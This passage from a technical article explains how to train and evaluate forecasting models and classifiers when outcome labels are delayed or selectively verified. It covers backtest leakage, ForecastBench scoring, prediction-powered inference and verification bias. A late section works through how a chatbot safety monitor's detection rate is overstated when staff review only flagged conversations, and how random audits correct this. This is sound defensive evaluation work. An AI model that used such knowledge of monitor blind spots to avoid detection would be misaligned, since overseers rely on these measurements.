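But the chance that a question is kept depends on its answer. If the developer estimates that chance only from the question's topic, all 62 kept questions in the example could get the same weight, and the share of "yes" answers would stay at 44%. Correcting the share requires information about the missing questions. The developer could draw a random half of the 38 missing questions, have people find the answers, and count each of these questions twice. On average, this adds 3 "yes" and 35 "no" questions, which brings the totals back to 30 "yes" and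 70 "no". People would have to look up only 19 answers, which would take about four hours at 13 minutes each.

Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests, because doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to examine further. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) summarizes evidence that this selection can bias both training and evaluation.

Fixing a waiting window is simpler. The developer sets a date for each question, such as 60 days after its deadline, and leaves the question out of training until then even if the answer is already known. This prevents early "yes" answers from entering the data before the matching "no" answers. For evaluation, Lehmann similarly recommends including only questions whose scheduled date has passed. An answer still missing at the end of the window can count as "no" if the question asks whether an institution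 will confirm the event by then. A developer with a good model of the delays could instead use the likelihood developed in advertising for pending cases as the reward.

### Rewards that arrive after the model has changed

All of these fixes lengthen the wait for a reward, and the model continues to train on other questions in the meantime. By the time the reward arrives, the model might no longer produce the attempt it applies to.

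Suppose that in March a model makes four forecasts of an event's probability: 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. In May the authority announces that the event did not happen. The 0.6 forecast was the best and has an advantage of +0.30, so training makes it more likely. But the model has improved since March and would now forecast 0.3. The update pushes it back toward 0.6, which was good only compared with the other March forecasts.

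The usual correction is an importance weight, the probability that the current model would produce the attempt divided by the probability that the old model would. Language models write in tokens, or short pieces of text, and the weight for a whole attempt is the product of these ratios for each token. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% less likely, the weight is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37. If each has become 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004, and the attempt has almost no effect on training. Tokens that have become more likely can produce very large weights, so developers usually cap the weights.

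Other researchers have studied old attempts because reusing them makes training more efficient. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per set of attempts rose from 4 to 16. According to *BAPO* (2025), older data make training less stable and the model's attempts less varied. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that traced the collapse of some training runs to a bias that came from old attempts and grew from one round to the next. But *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that old attempts still contain useful information, and that most of the damage came from updates that lower the probability of text the current model would hardly ever write.

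Waiting for official confirmations would make the model's attempts much older, by the time it learns from them, than those in these tests. In FutureWorld, the model makes each evening's attempts half an hour before it learns from the previous evening's, so each set is one round of training old when its rewards arrive. With about 322 usable questions and batches of 32, a round takes at least ten updates. If the answers took 60 days, the attempts would be at least 600 updates old.

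The answer to a question doesn't become outdated in this way, so a developer can discard the old attempts and have the current model try the question again. This is easy in Future-as-Label, where the evidence for each question is a fixed set of articles. It is harder in FutureWorld, because a model that searches the live web in May to answer a question from March may find the answer. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) avoids this problem with a searchable archive that shows the model only articles published by the forecast date.

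Ye and colleagues trained a model in that archive to forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, and used the outcome to reward every forecast. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. On later test events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it is not comparable with the scores above. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. The approach is promising when confirmations are scarce, although four forecasts of one event provide less information than forecasts of four separate events because they all depend on the same chance outcome.

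### Rewards that do not wait for the outcome

Some developers avoid the delay by replacing the outcome with a signal that is available immediately. Levy used the current price on Polymarket, a prediction market, as the correct answer for 512 unresolved questions. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, which is much less noisy than a single "yes" or "no". After training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. In a separate experiment with actual outcomes, the models ended up answering 50% to every question, though a flaw in the reward calculation may have contributed.

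A model trained this way learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes. The method also works only where many people trade, and few people bet on whether a veterinary authority will confirm bird flu in a particular district.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (November 2026) reward the quality of the research instead. Another language model, which doesn't know the outcome, grades each stage of an attempt on its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. An invented fact brings the lowest possible reward. On 229 resolved questions from a public benchmark, the Brier score fell from 0.198 before training to 0.151 after.

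Several changes contributed to this result, including teaching the model to summarize its findings at intervals and clear its working memory. The model scored 0.192 with the summaries and some training on examples, before any rewards. The same training method with rewards but without the summaries reached only 0.197. The rewards seem to help mainly when the grader can judge short stages of work separately.

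Chai and colleagues justify their approach with a check of 150 attempts at 30 live questions, in which attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But thirty questions may be too few to show a difference, or some of the errors on their list may do little harm to forecasts. Distinguishing these explanations requires many more resolved questions, so grading the process only delays the need for outcomes.

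*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempts the same open question several times. When new evidence shows that an earlier attempt missed something, the system writes itself brief advice, such as which source to check. Once the outcome is known, it can keep, revise or delete that advice. Because the advice changes the model's instructions and not its parameters, a mistaken lesson is easier to undo than a mistaken update to the model.

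### Predicting the event or its confirmation

Some questions are about the official act itself. Nobody is prime minister of Ukraine until parliament votes, so a model that predicts the announcement also predicts the appointment. A bird flu outbreak, by contrast, happens whether or not a laboratory confirms it.

If a model's reward depends on confirmation within 60 days, and false confirmations are negligible, the forecast with the highest expected reward is:

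probability of confirmation = *q* × *c*

Here *q* is the probability of the event and *c* is the probability that the institution confirms a real event in time. Suppose two countries each have a 30% chance of an outbreak. The first confirms 90% of its outbreaks within the window, and the second, which has weaker laboratories, confirms 30%. A perfectly trained model would forecast 27% for the first country and 9% for the second. A health agency that used these forecasts to decide where to send help would neglect the second country.

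The same forecasts would suit a trader, because prediction markets pay out on the externally verified outcome (*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, 2026).

More training on the same rewards makes a model better at predicting confirmations, and some of what it learns will be about the institution that issues them. It may learn that a ministry publishes little in August or that one province rarely sends samples. Similar problems could arise in medicine, where *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) applies the Future-as-Label method to patients' outcomes. If a hospital's records omit complications that another hospital treated, a model rewarded on those records will learn to predict lower risks for patients who tend to go to other hospitals.

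If a developer asks the model for *q* and *c* separately but rewards it only on their product, the model can earn the full reward with the wrong pair, because 30% × 0.3 and 10% × 0.9 both equal 9%. To separate the two, somebody has to test a random sample of flocks, whether or not anyone has reported illness. The developer can then reward the model's estimates of *q* directly, and comparing the test results with the official record shows how large *c* is.

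## Evaluating a system before its outcomes are known

A developer can test a forecasting model on open questions and wait for the answers, or test it on past questions whose answers are known. Waiting gives cleaner results, because answers can't leak before they exist, but it can take years. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered questions for a benchmark called ForecastBench. Ninety of the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that only 57 of those 90 had resolved two years later.

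Few developers can wait that long to compare two versions of a model. Even the shorter live tests that Chai and colleagues used took a week or more, so they also ran a backtest on resolved questions from Polymarket. In a backtest, the developer picks a past date, limits the model to information from before that date, and asks about events that have happened since. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a backtest in which the model researches each question in an archive that ends at the forecast date.

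### How a backtest gives away answers

A backtest can only use questions that have resolved, and that fact alone sometimes reveals the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest built in 2025 could include the question. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a question resolved by 2025 could only have resolved as "no". A model that knows the date of the test can infer this without knowing anything about her health.

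Some questions can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". For example, whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve as "no" only in 2036, so if the question appears in a set of resolved questions today, the answer must be "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues looked for such questions in two published datasets. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% in Tao and colleagues' dataset, had resolved early and required no forecasting.

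These shares are large enough to change a score noticeably. If a model that would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20 answers the giveaway questions perfectly, its average falls to 0.192 in the first dataset and 0.18 in the second. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a gap of 0.02, the same size as the drop in the second dataset, between the superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025. There is no proof that any model has used this shortcut. If all models used it equally, their ranking would stay the same, but some may be better at it than others.

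Paleka, Goel and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could be checked at the time of the test. This rule excludes the question about the Queen in 2025 but allows it after the date of her hundredth birthday, and it excludes the question about Sudan until 2036. Lehmann's advice to score only questions whose scheduled date has passed has the same effect. The rule also suits training data, where dropping unresolved questions causes a similar bias.

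The rule excludes questions, especially long-range ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues acknowledge this but do not measure it. The loss is worst for new models, because the events must also have happened after the model's training data ended. If the data end in June and the test takes place in September, only questions about those three months remain. A model that predicts well a few weeks ahead may not do so years ahead. The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) kept only questions from two forecasting sites that had resolved, and had been due to resolve, between May 1 and August 15, 2024. This left just over 500 questions, of which 242 passed a quality check.

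### Leaks through searches and training data

Even when the deadlines have been checked, later information can get into the model's research. Search engines can restrict results by date, but the dates are often wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from before that month. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. The order of the results can also leak information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles on US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Filtering out pages that mention the outcome doesn't restore the order in which a search engine would have listed the rest in 2019.

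Databases cause the same problem when they overwrite old figures. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers, so a backtest needs the data as it stood on the forecast date.

The end date that developers give for a model's training data is also unreliable. OpenAI listed October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues told the model that its data ended in November, it correctly dated a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents to November 15. It may have guessed, since a visit was already under discussion in October. Testing only on events after the model's release is safer but leaves even fewer questions.

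Developers can generate more questions from news articles, but the wording may reveal the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions and gave it no articles to read. It got up to 80% right on the four-choice questions in one dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Questions that people wrote before the event therefore seem to contain far fewer clues.

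A backtest over a single period can also reward a lucky bet. Many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a model that treated one result as certain would have done either very well or very badly on all of them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin flip that sets the probability of every event in the test to 2/3 if it lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed should give each event a probability of 1/2, which gets an average log score of −0.69 either way. Always forecasting 2/3 gets −0.64 after heads and −0.87 after tails, and always forecasting 1/3 gets the same scores reversed. In a long test, one of these two strategies will almost certainly beat forecasting 1/2. Live tests have this problem too, but a backtest can more easily cover several periods with different forecast dates.

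Because of such leaks, the review *AI forecasting in 2026* questions backtests reported to show language models beating top human forecasters. Stronger evidence now comes from live questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had not made new forecasts since 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the sets of questions.

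### Market prices before and after the outcome

ForecastBench asks 500 questions every two weeks, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), the organizers' software at first scored forecasts on open market questions every night, using the squared difference between each forecast and the previous day's market price. When a question resolved, the Brier score replaced this provisional score.

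The provisional score, (*p* − *m*)² for a forecast *p* and a market price *m*, measures agreement with the market. If the price equals the true probability, the score ranks forecasters in the same order as the expected Brier score. If the price is wrong, the score penalizes forecasters who correct it. Suppose an event has a price of 0.30 and a true probability of 0.10. A forecaster who correctly says 0.10 gets a provisional score of 0.04, while one who copies the price gets a perfect 0. But the first forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.13. Market prices usually become more accurate as the outcome approaches, which makes the provisional score more reliable, but the score can never show that a system is better than the market.

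Copying is a concern because many models receive the market price along with the question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

The main leaderboard now uses the price differently. It scores market questions once they have resolved, and the market's own error indicates how difficult each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for question *i*:

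adjusted score = (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)² − (*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)² + average difficulty

Here *o*ᵢ is the outcome and *m*ᵢ is the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 0.30 and the event happened, the market's squared error was 0.49. A forecast of 0.40 had a squared error of 0.36, so it gets a credit of 0.13. Someone who submits the market price gets neither a credit nor a penalty. The other half of the benchmark is questions generated from data series, such as stock prices or counts of riots. These questions have no market price, so the organizers estimate their difficulty from how all the systems did on them.

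Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50 before the adjustment for difficulty. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, at first described the index as a proper scoring rule, a mistake the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged after a reader pointed it out. On a single question with a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecaster can expect an index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while one who says 100% can expect 70. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over hundreds of questions, and the index always ranks systems in the same order as the underlying scores.

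Dominus used the benchmark's public data to calculate that in August 2026, submitting the market price shown in the prompt would have given an index of 70.93 on market questions. The organizers' simple models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it would have scored higher. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. This comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI came closest to beating the market.

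The index can also change even if the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts two years earlier. Their advantage over the market had not changed, but the average difficulty in the formula had risen by more than a third as the pool of resolved questions changed. Index values are therefore comparable only with others from the same day.

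Questions get easier as their resolution approaches, so a forecast from the final day is usually more accurate than one from the week before. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a benchmark that accounts for this by comparing each forecast with the market price at the time it was made. The benchmark leaves out forecasts from the last three hours, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

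### Checking whether the forecasts fit together

Consistency checks can find errors in a model's forecasts without an outcome or a market. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability of bird flu in one province and a 50% probability that an outbreak there would spread to the next province. The probability of both should then be 20%. If the model gives 30%, at least one of the three probabilities is wrong.

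Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured the size of such contradictions by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If the model gives an event a probability of *a* and gives its opposite a probability of *b*, the profit is:

−2 × ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The score is zero if the probabilities *a* and *b* add up to 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.01, the level at which a check counts as failed. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

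They ran ten kinds of check on several language models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. The table shows some of the correlations. A positive number means that less consistent models also made worse forecasts.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as in the bird flu example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
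| Conditional probability with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is probably too optimistic, since it is the highest of many and comes from a small group of models. General ability may explain part of it, because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, since the models' error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional probability checks did well on both sets of questions, so they are the best candidates for practical use.

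A model can pass many consistency checks without any information about the events it forecasts. One that answers 50% to every question passes the check on an event and its opposite, although it fails the check on conditional probability. A model whose forecasts are coherent but wrong passes every check. Consistency is also a poor training target. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the checks they were based on, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks.

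They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. These checks can already expose contradictions in long-range forecasts, but nobody knows yet whether the correlations hold over several years.

### Early outcomes as a substitute

A surrogate outcome is an early result used in place of a later one. For example, before doctors know whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, they may judge it by whether tumors shrink.

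ForecastBench uses a preliminary leaderboard as a surrogate of this kind. A new system appears there as soon as 225 of its questions from data series have resolved, usually after about ten days. It joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the preliminary rankings robust. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

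However, the early board measures only short-range forecasts of data series and contains no market questions. Performance on the two types can differ. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best language model on data series, while GPT-4.5 led on market questions, helped by the market prices in its prompt. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data series in May 2026, but none ranked above them on market questions until July. The main leaderboard also depends on which questions have resolved early. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved and that most of these had short horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the benchmark's design supports the criticism. Some data-series questions have ten-year horizons, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists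 market questions with resolution dates as late as 2050.

A surrogate, an early result used in place of the official one, ranks two systems correctly if it implies the same chance of official confirmation for both. Suppose two outbreak detectors each raise 100 alerts, and a rapid field test gives results months before official confirmation. The test is positive for 60 of detector A's alerts and 50 of detector B's, so A looks better. But if the authority later confirms 50% of A's positives, 80% of B's, and none of the negatives, B has 40 confirmed alerts and A only 30. This could happen if A searches mostly in places where another disease also triggers the rapid test. A developer can look for such differences in older alerts that already have both results, as long as neither detector has changed much since.

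### Accuracy estimated from the model's own confidence

A classifier's stated probabilities determine its expected accuracy and Brier score if it is well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. If *p* is the probability it gives each event, its expected accuracy is the average of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and its expected Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*).

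Suppose a classifier gives 600 alerts a 90% probability of being real and another 400 a 60% probability. If these probabilities are accurate, it should be right about 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.15. But if only 70% of the first group turn out to be real, its accuracy is 66% and its Brier score is about 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. The estimate can't detect this error because it is calculated only from the classifier's own probabilities.

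Estimating accuracy from a model's own probabilities is a dangerous way to choose between models because it favors overconfident ones. A classifier that gives every alert a 99% probability has an estimated accuracy of 99%, whatever its true accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that even a forecaster that separates likely from unlikely events well, and earns a good Brier score, can be overconfident.

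A developer can correct the probabilities using older cases whose labels are final. If only 70% of the alerts given a 90% probability last year were real, the developer replaces 90% with 70% before making the estimate. This works while the relationship between stated and actual probabilities stays the same. It fails after a sudden change, such as a new virus strain with different symptoms, which is when a developer most needs an early estimate.

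### Combining many cheap labels with a few confirmed ones

Developers often have a few official confirmations and many unofficial labels, such as a language model's judgments of whether each alert is real. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the confirmed cases to measure the error in the unofficial labels and subtracts it from the result calculated with those labels.

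Let *f* be the cheap label and *y* the official one, each either 0 or 1. With *N* cases that have only a cheap label and *n* cases that have both, the estimated share of real events is:

estimate = average of *f* over the *N* cases + average of (*y* − *f*) over the *n* cases

If the confirmed cases are a random sample, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the cheap labels are. Good cheap labels make it more precise. Its variance is:

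variance of *f* / *N* + variance of (*y* − *f*) / *n*

For example, an outbreak detector has raised 10,000 alerts, and a language model judges 30% of them to be real. The veterinary authority has tested another 200 alerts, chosen at random. The table compares its findings with the language model's labels for those 200.

| | Authority: real | Authority: not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: real | 44 | 20 | 64 |
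| Language model: not real | 4 | 132 | 136 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

In this sample, the language model classified 32% of the alerts as real, and the authority confirmed 24%. The correction is therefore −8 percentage points, and the estimate is 30% − 8% = 22%.

The 95% interval is 22% plus or minus 4.8 points. Using only the 200 alerts the authority tested would give 24% plus or minus 5.9 points. Without the unconfirmed labels, the authority would have had to test about 310 alerts to get the narrower interval. The unconfirmed labels alone would have given a wrong estimate of 30% with a very narrow interval.

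A later version of the method multiplies the proxy labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 removes them, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 22.7%, plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. If the proxy labels are useless, the best weight falls toward zero, so they do little harm.

The same calculation works for other measures. To estimate a forecaster's Brier score, the developer calculates the score for all cases using the unofficial labels, then scores the confirmed cases with both sets of labels and adds the average difference, official minus unofficial.

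All of this depends on which cases the authority confirms first. Suppose half of the 10,000 alerts concern poultry and half concern wild birds:

| | Poultry | Wild birds | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's share of real alerts | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| True share | 30% | 14% | 22% |
| Correction needed | −2 points | −14 points | −8 points |

Farmers send samples quickly, so the first 200 confirmations are all for poultry. The developer measures an error of 2 points on these and applies it to every alert, which gives an estimate of 28% when the true value is 22%. If the language model and the authority disagree on 12% of the poultry alerts, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 33% and excludes the true value. More early confirmations would make this worse by narrowing the interval around 28%.

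If the first 200 confirmations include 20 wild birds, the developer can calculate separate corrections for wild birds and for the rest, then average the two. The estimate is right on average if the confirmed cases are typical of their group, but half of the estimate depends on only 20 cases. If the language model is wrong about a fifth of the wild-bird alerts, the interval widens to about 10 points either way, and the developer would have learned more from 100 randomly chosen alerts.

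### Which of several predictions to score

Many systems keep learning while they wait for a label, so they can revise a prediction several times before anyone knows whether it was right. A common way to test a classifier on a data stream, which is a steady flow of cases, is to record its prediction just before each label arrives, score that prediction, and then train the classifier on the label. When labels come late, this method scores only the last prediction the classifier makes for each case.

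In *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet compared the final prediction for each case with the first and intermediate ones. They divided each case's waiting time into 100 equal parts and measured the accuracy in each part, so that a flight that lands after two hours and one that lands after ten can contribute equally to every part.

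To combine the results, they use a weighted average in which early predictions can count for more:

score = Σ *A*(*b*) × (1/*α*)^(*b*/*B*) / Σ (1/*α*)^(*b*/*B*)

*A*(*b*) is the accuracy in part *b*, with *b* = 0 for the first prediction, and *B* is the number of parts. All parts count equally when *α* = 1. When *α* = 2, the first prediction counts twice as much as predictions in the last part of the wait. The formula leaves out the final prediction, made as the label arrives.

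The choice of *α* can change which classifier scores higher. Suppose one classifier is right 60% of the time at first, 70% halfway through and 80% near the end, and another is right 67% of the time throughout. With *α* = 1, the three weights are equal and the first classifier scores higher, with 70%. With *α* = 4, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first classifier scores lower, with 65.7%. Grzenda and colleagues suggest equal weights for a display of bus arrival times, because passengers rely on every update, and heavier early weights for bankruptcy predictions, because a late warning is of little use.

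They tested seven methods on six data streams, using *α* = 1 for flights and *α* = 2 for the rest. The table shows which method was most accurate by each measure.

| Data stream | First prediction | Final prediction | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delays | Majority class, 48.5% | Nearest neighbors, 50.3% | Majority class, 48.5% |
| Electricity prices | Nearest neighbors, 64.4% | No change, 85.4% | Nearest neighbors, 63.0% |
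| Forest types | Naive Bayes, 61.1% | Adaptive random forest, 80.9% | Naive Bayes, 64.2% |
| Simulated moving boundary | Naive Bayes and Hoeffding tree, 75.6% | Nearest neighbors, 92.8% | Naive Bayes, 83.4% |
| Simulated loan applications | Hoeffding tree, 56.8% | Adaptive Hoeffding tree, 66.6% | Hoeffding tree, 60.5% |
| Simulated digit display | Hoeffding tree, 59.6% | Hoeffding tree, 66.3% | Hoeffding tree, 62.4% |

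In five of the six streams, the method with the best final predictions did not have the best first predictions. The most extreme case was electricity, where the "no change" method, which repeats the last label that arrived, had the best final predictions. It did well just before a label arrived because the previous label showed how prices had moved a moment earlier, and prices tend to keep moving the same way. A day or more earlier, when a power company would need the forecast, it was right only 49.8% of the time. A developer who looked only at final predictions would have chosen a method that was useless in practice.

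In each of these tests, the method with the most accurate first predictions also had the highest weighted average. The weighted average was more useful for showing whether updates helped. On the electricity data, the nearest-neighbors method, which relies on the most recent cases, had a lower weighted average than first-prediction accuracy, because prices follow daily and weekly cycles and the latest cases were sometimes a poor guide.

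All three measures leave out cases whose labels have not arrived. If slow cases are harder to predict, the scores in every column of such a table will be too high. The division into equal parts also works only in hindsight, since nobody knows how far along a pending case is until its label arrives. For official confirmations, a developer can fix the scoring dates in advance, such as the day of the alert and 7 and 30 days later. Comparisons between those dates should use only alerts that were still unconfirmed on day 30. Otherwise the easy cases drop out before the later dates, and the system can seem to get worse as it receives more information.

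## When confirmation depends on the case or on the system's own output

Waiting for labels helps only if somebody eventually checks every case. In selective verification, people check only some cases, often those a system has flagged, much as the press covers only some AI incidents. The other cases stay unlabeled however long a developer waits. Delays can also depend on the case. If severe incidents take longer to confirm than minor ones, each month's labels eventually become complete, but severe cases are always underrepresented in the labels for the most recent months.

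Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a day, 100 of them harmful. An automated monitor flags 300 conversations, and staff review only those.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Neither flagged nor reviewed | 40 | 9,660 | 9,700 |

The staff know of 60 harmful conversations, and the monitor flagged all of them, so its measured detection rate is 100%, though the true rate is 60%. Its measured false alarm rate is also 100%, because every harmless conversation the staff have read was flagged. The true rate is 240/9,900, or 2.4%. The reviews do give the right precision: 20% of flags are correct.

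Similar figures have caused public confusion. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. Internal researchers estimated that the company removed less than 5% of all hate speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Both figures can be true, because the first leaves out hate speech the company did not find. Facebook (2021) replied that it also publishes the prevalence of hate speech, meaning how much of it users see, so that people can judge the company by that measure. Prevalence is the better measure here, but estimating it requires checking posts that nobody has flagged.

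### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction for medical screening tests, where doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal result. For the monitor, it starts from the definition of the detection rate:

detection rate = *n*₁*p*₁ / (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₀*p*₀)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, which the company's logs contain. The harmful shares of the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₀, which nobody knows without reviewing every conversation. Begg and Greenes assume that, within each group, the chance of a review does not depend on whether the case is harmful. The reviewed cases are then typical of their group, and their harmful shares can replace *p*₁ and *p*₀. If staff review *r*₁ flagged conversations and find *h*₁ harmful ones, and likewise *r*₀ and *h*₀ among the unflagged, the formula becomes:

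detection rate = (*n*₁*h*₁/*r*₁) / (*n*₁*h*₁/*r*₁ + *n*₀*h*₀/*r*₀)

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan therefore detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy scales the 50 up to 100 × 50/75 = 67 and the 5 up to 400 × 5/40 = 50, which lowers the estimated detection rate to 67/117, or 57%.

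The formula can't be used for the monitor yet, because staff have reviewed no unflagged conversations and *h*₀/*r*₀ is 0/0. Reviewing only the unflagged conversations that happen to reach staff could give a misleading estimate. Suppose users complain about 100 of them, and staff find that 20 are harmful. Applying that 20% to all 9,700 unflagged conversations gives 1,940 missed cases and a detection rate of 3%. But the 100 don't represent the rest, because people complain more about harmful conversations. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* gives the same warning about doctors who order further tests for reasons other than the result of the test under study.

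The company can fix this by treating complaints as a separate group, with 20 known harmful conversations, and drawing a random sample from the remaining 9,600. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of the correction to three screening tests. This extension also suits cases that reach reviewers through several routes.

Another shortcut is to give unreviewed cases a default label. If the company counts an unflagged conversation as harmless unless a user complains, and users complain about 20 of the 40 missed cases, the measured detection rate is 60/80, or 75%. Medical researchers call it differential verification when a study checks some patients with a weaker method. This tends to make a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of blood clots in the lungs in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal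 or nearly normal scans had the best available test.

### How many unflagged cases to review

A random audit of unflagged conversations satisfies the Begg-Greenes assumption, but it has to be large when missed cases are rare. Of the 9,700 unflagged conversations, 40 (0.41%) are harmful. If the company reviews a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, or 97, it will find 0.4 missed cases on average. The table shows what the company would conclude.

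| Missed cases found among 97 | Probability | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 17% or less |

None of the possible estimates is close to 60%. The most likely result is that the audit finds no missed cases and makes the monitor look perfect, although the monitor could still have missed almost 300.

To find ten missed cases on average, the company has to review 10/0.0041, or about 2,400 conversations, which would take about 200 hours at five minutes each. Most audits of this size would find between 5 and 15 missed cases, which puts the estimated detection rate between 75% and 50%.

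Published medical studies have the same weakness. In the example by Cronin and Vickers, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% of the results, mostly the suspicious ones. The test's true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. An ordinary study with 100 patients would have been about as precise.

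An audit can be smaller if it concentrates on conversations that the monitor almost flagged. Suppose the 1,000 conversations just below the threshold contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. The company reviews 500 of these and 500 of the other 8,700, and counts each harmful conversation it finds as 2 in the first group and as 17.4 in the second. The estimate is still right on average, and the 1,000 reviews are about as precise as 1,650 chosen at random from all 9,700. The company must still sample the low-scoring conversations, because the harmful conversations that a monitor misjudges most badly get the lowest scores.

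### Delays that differ between cases

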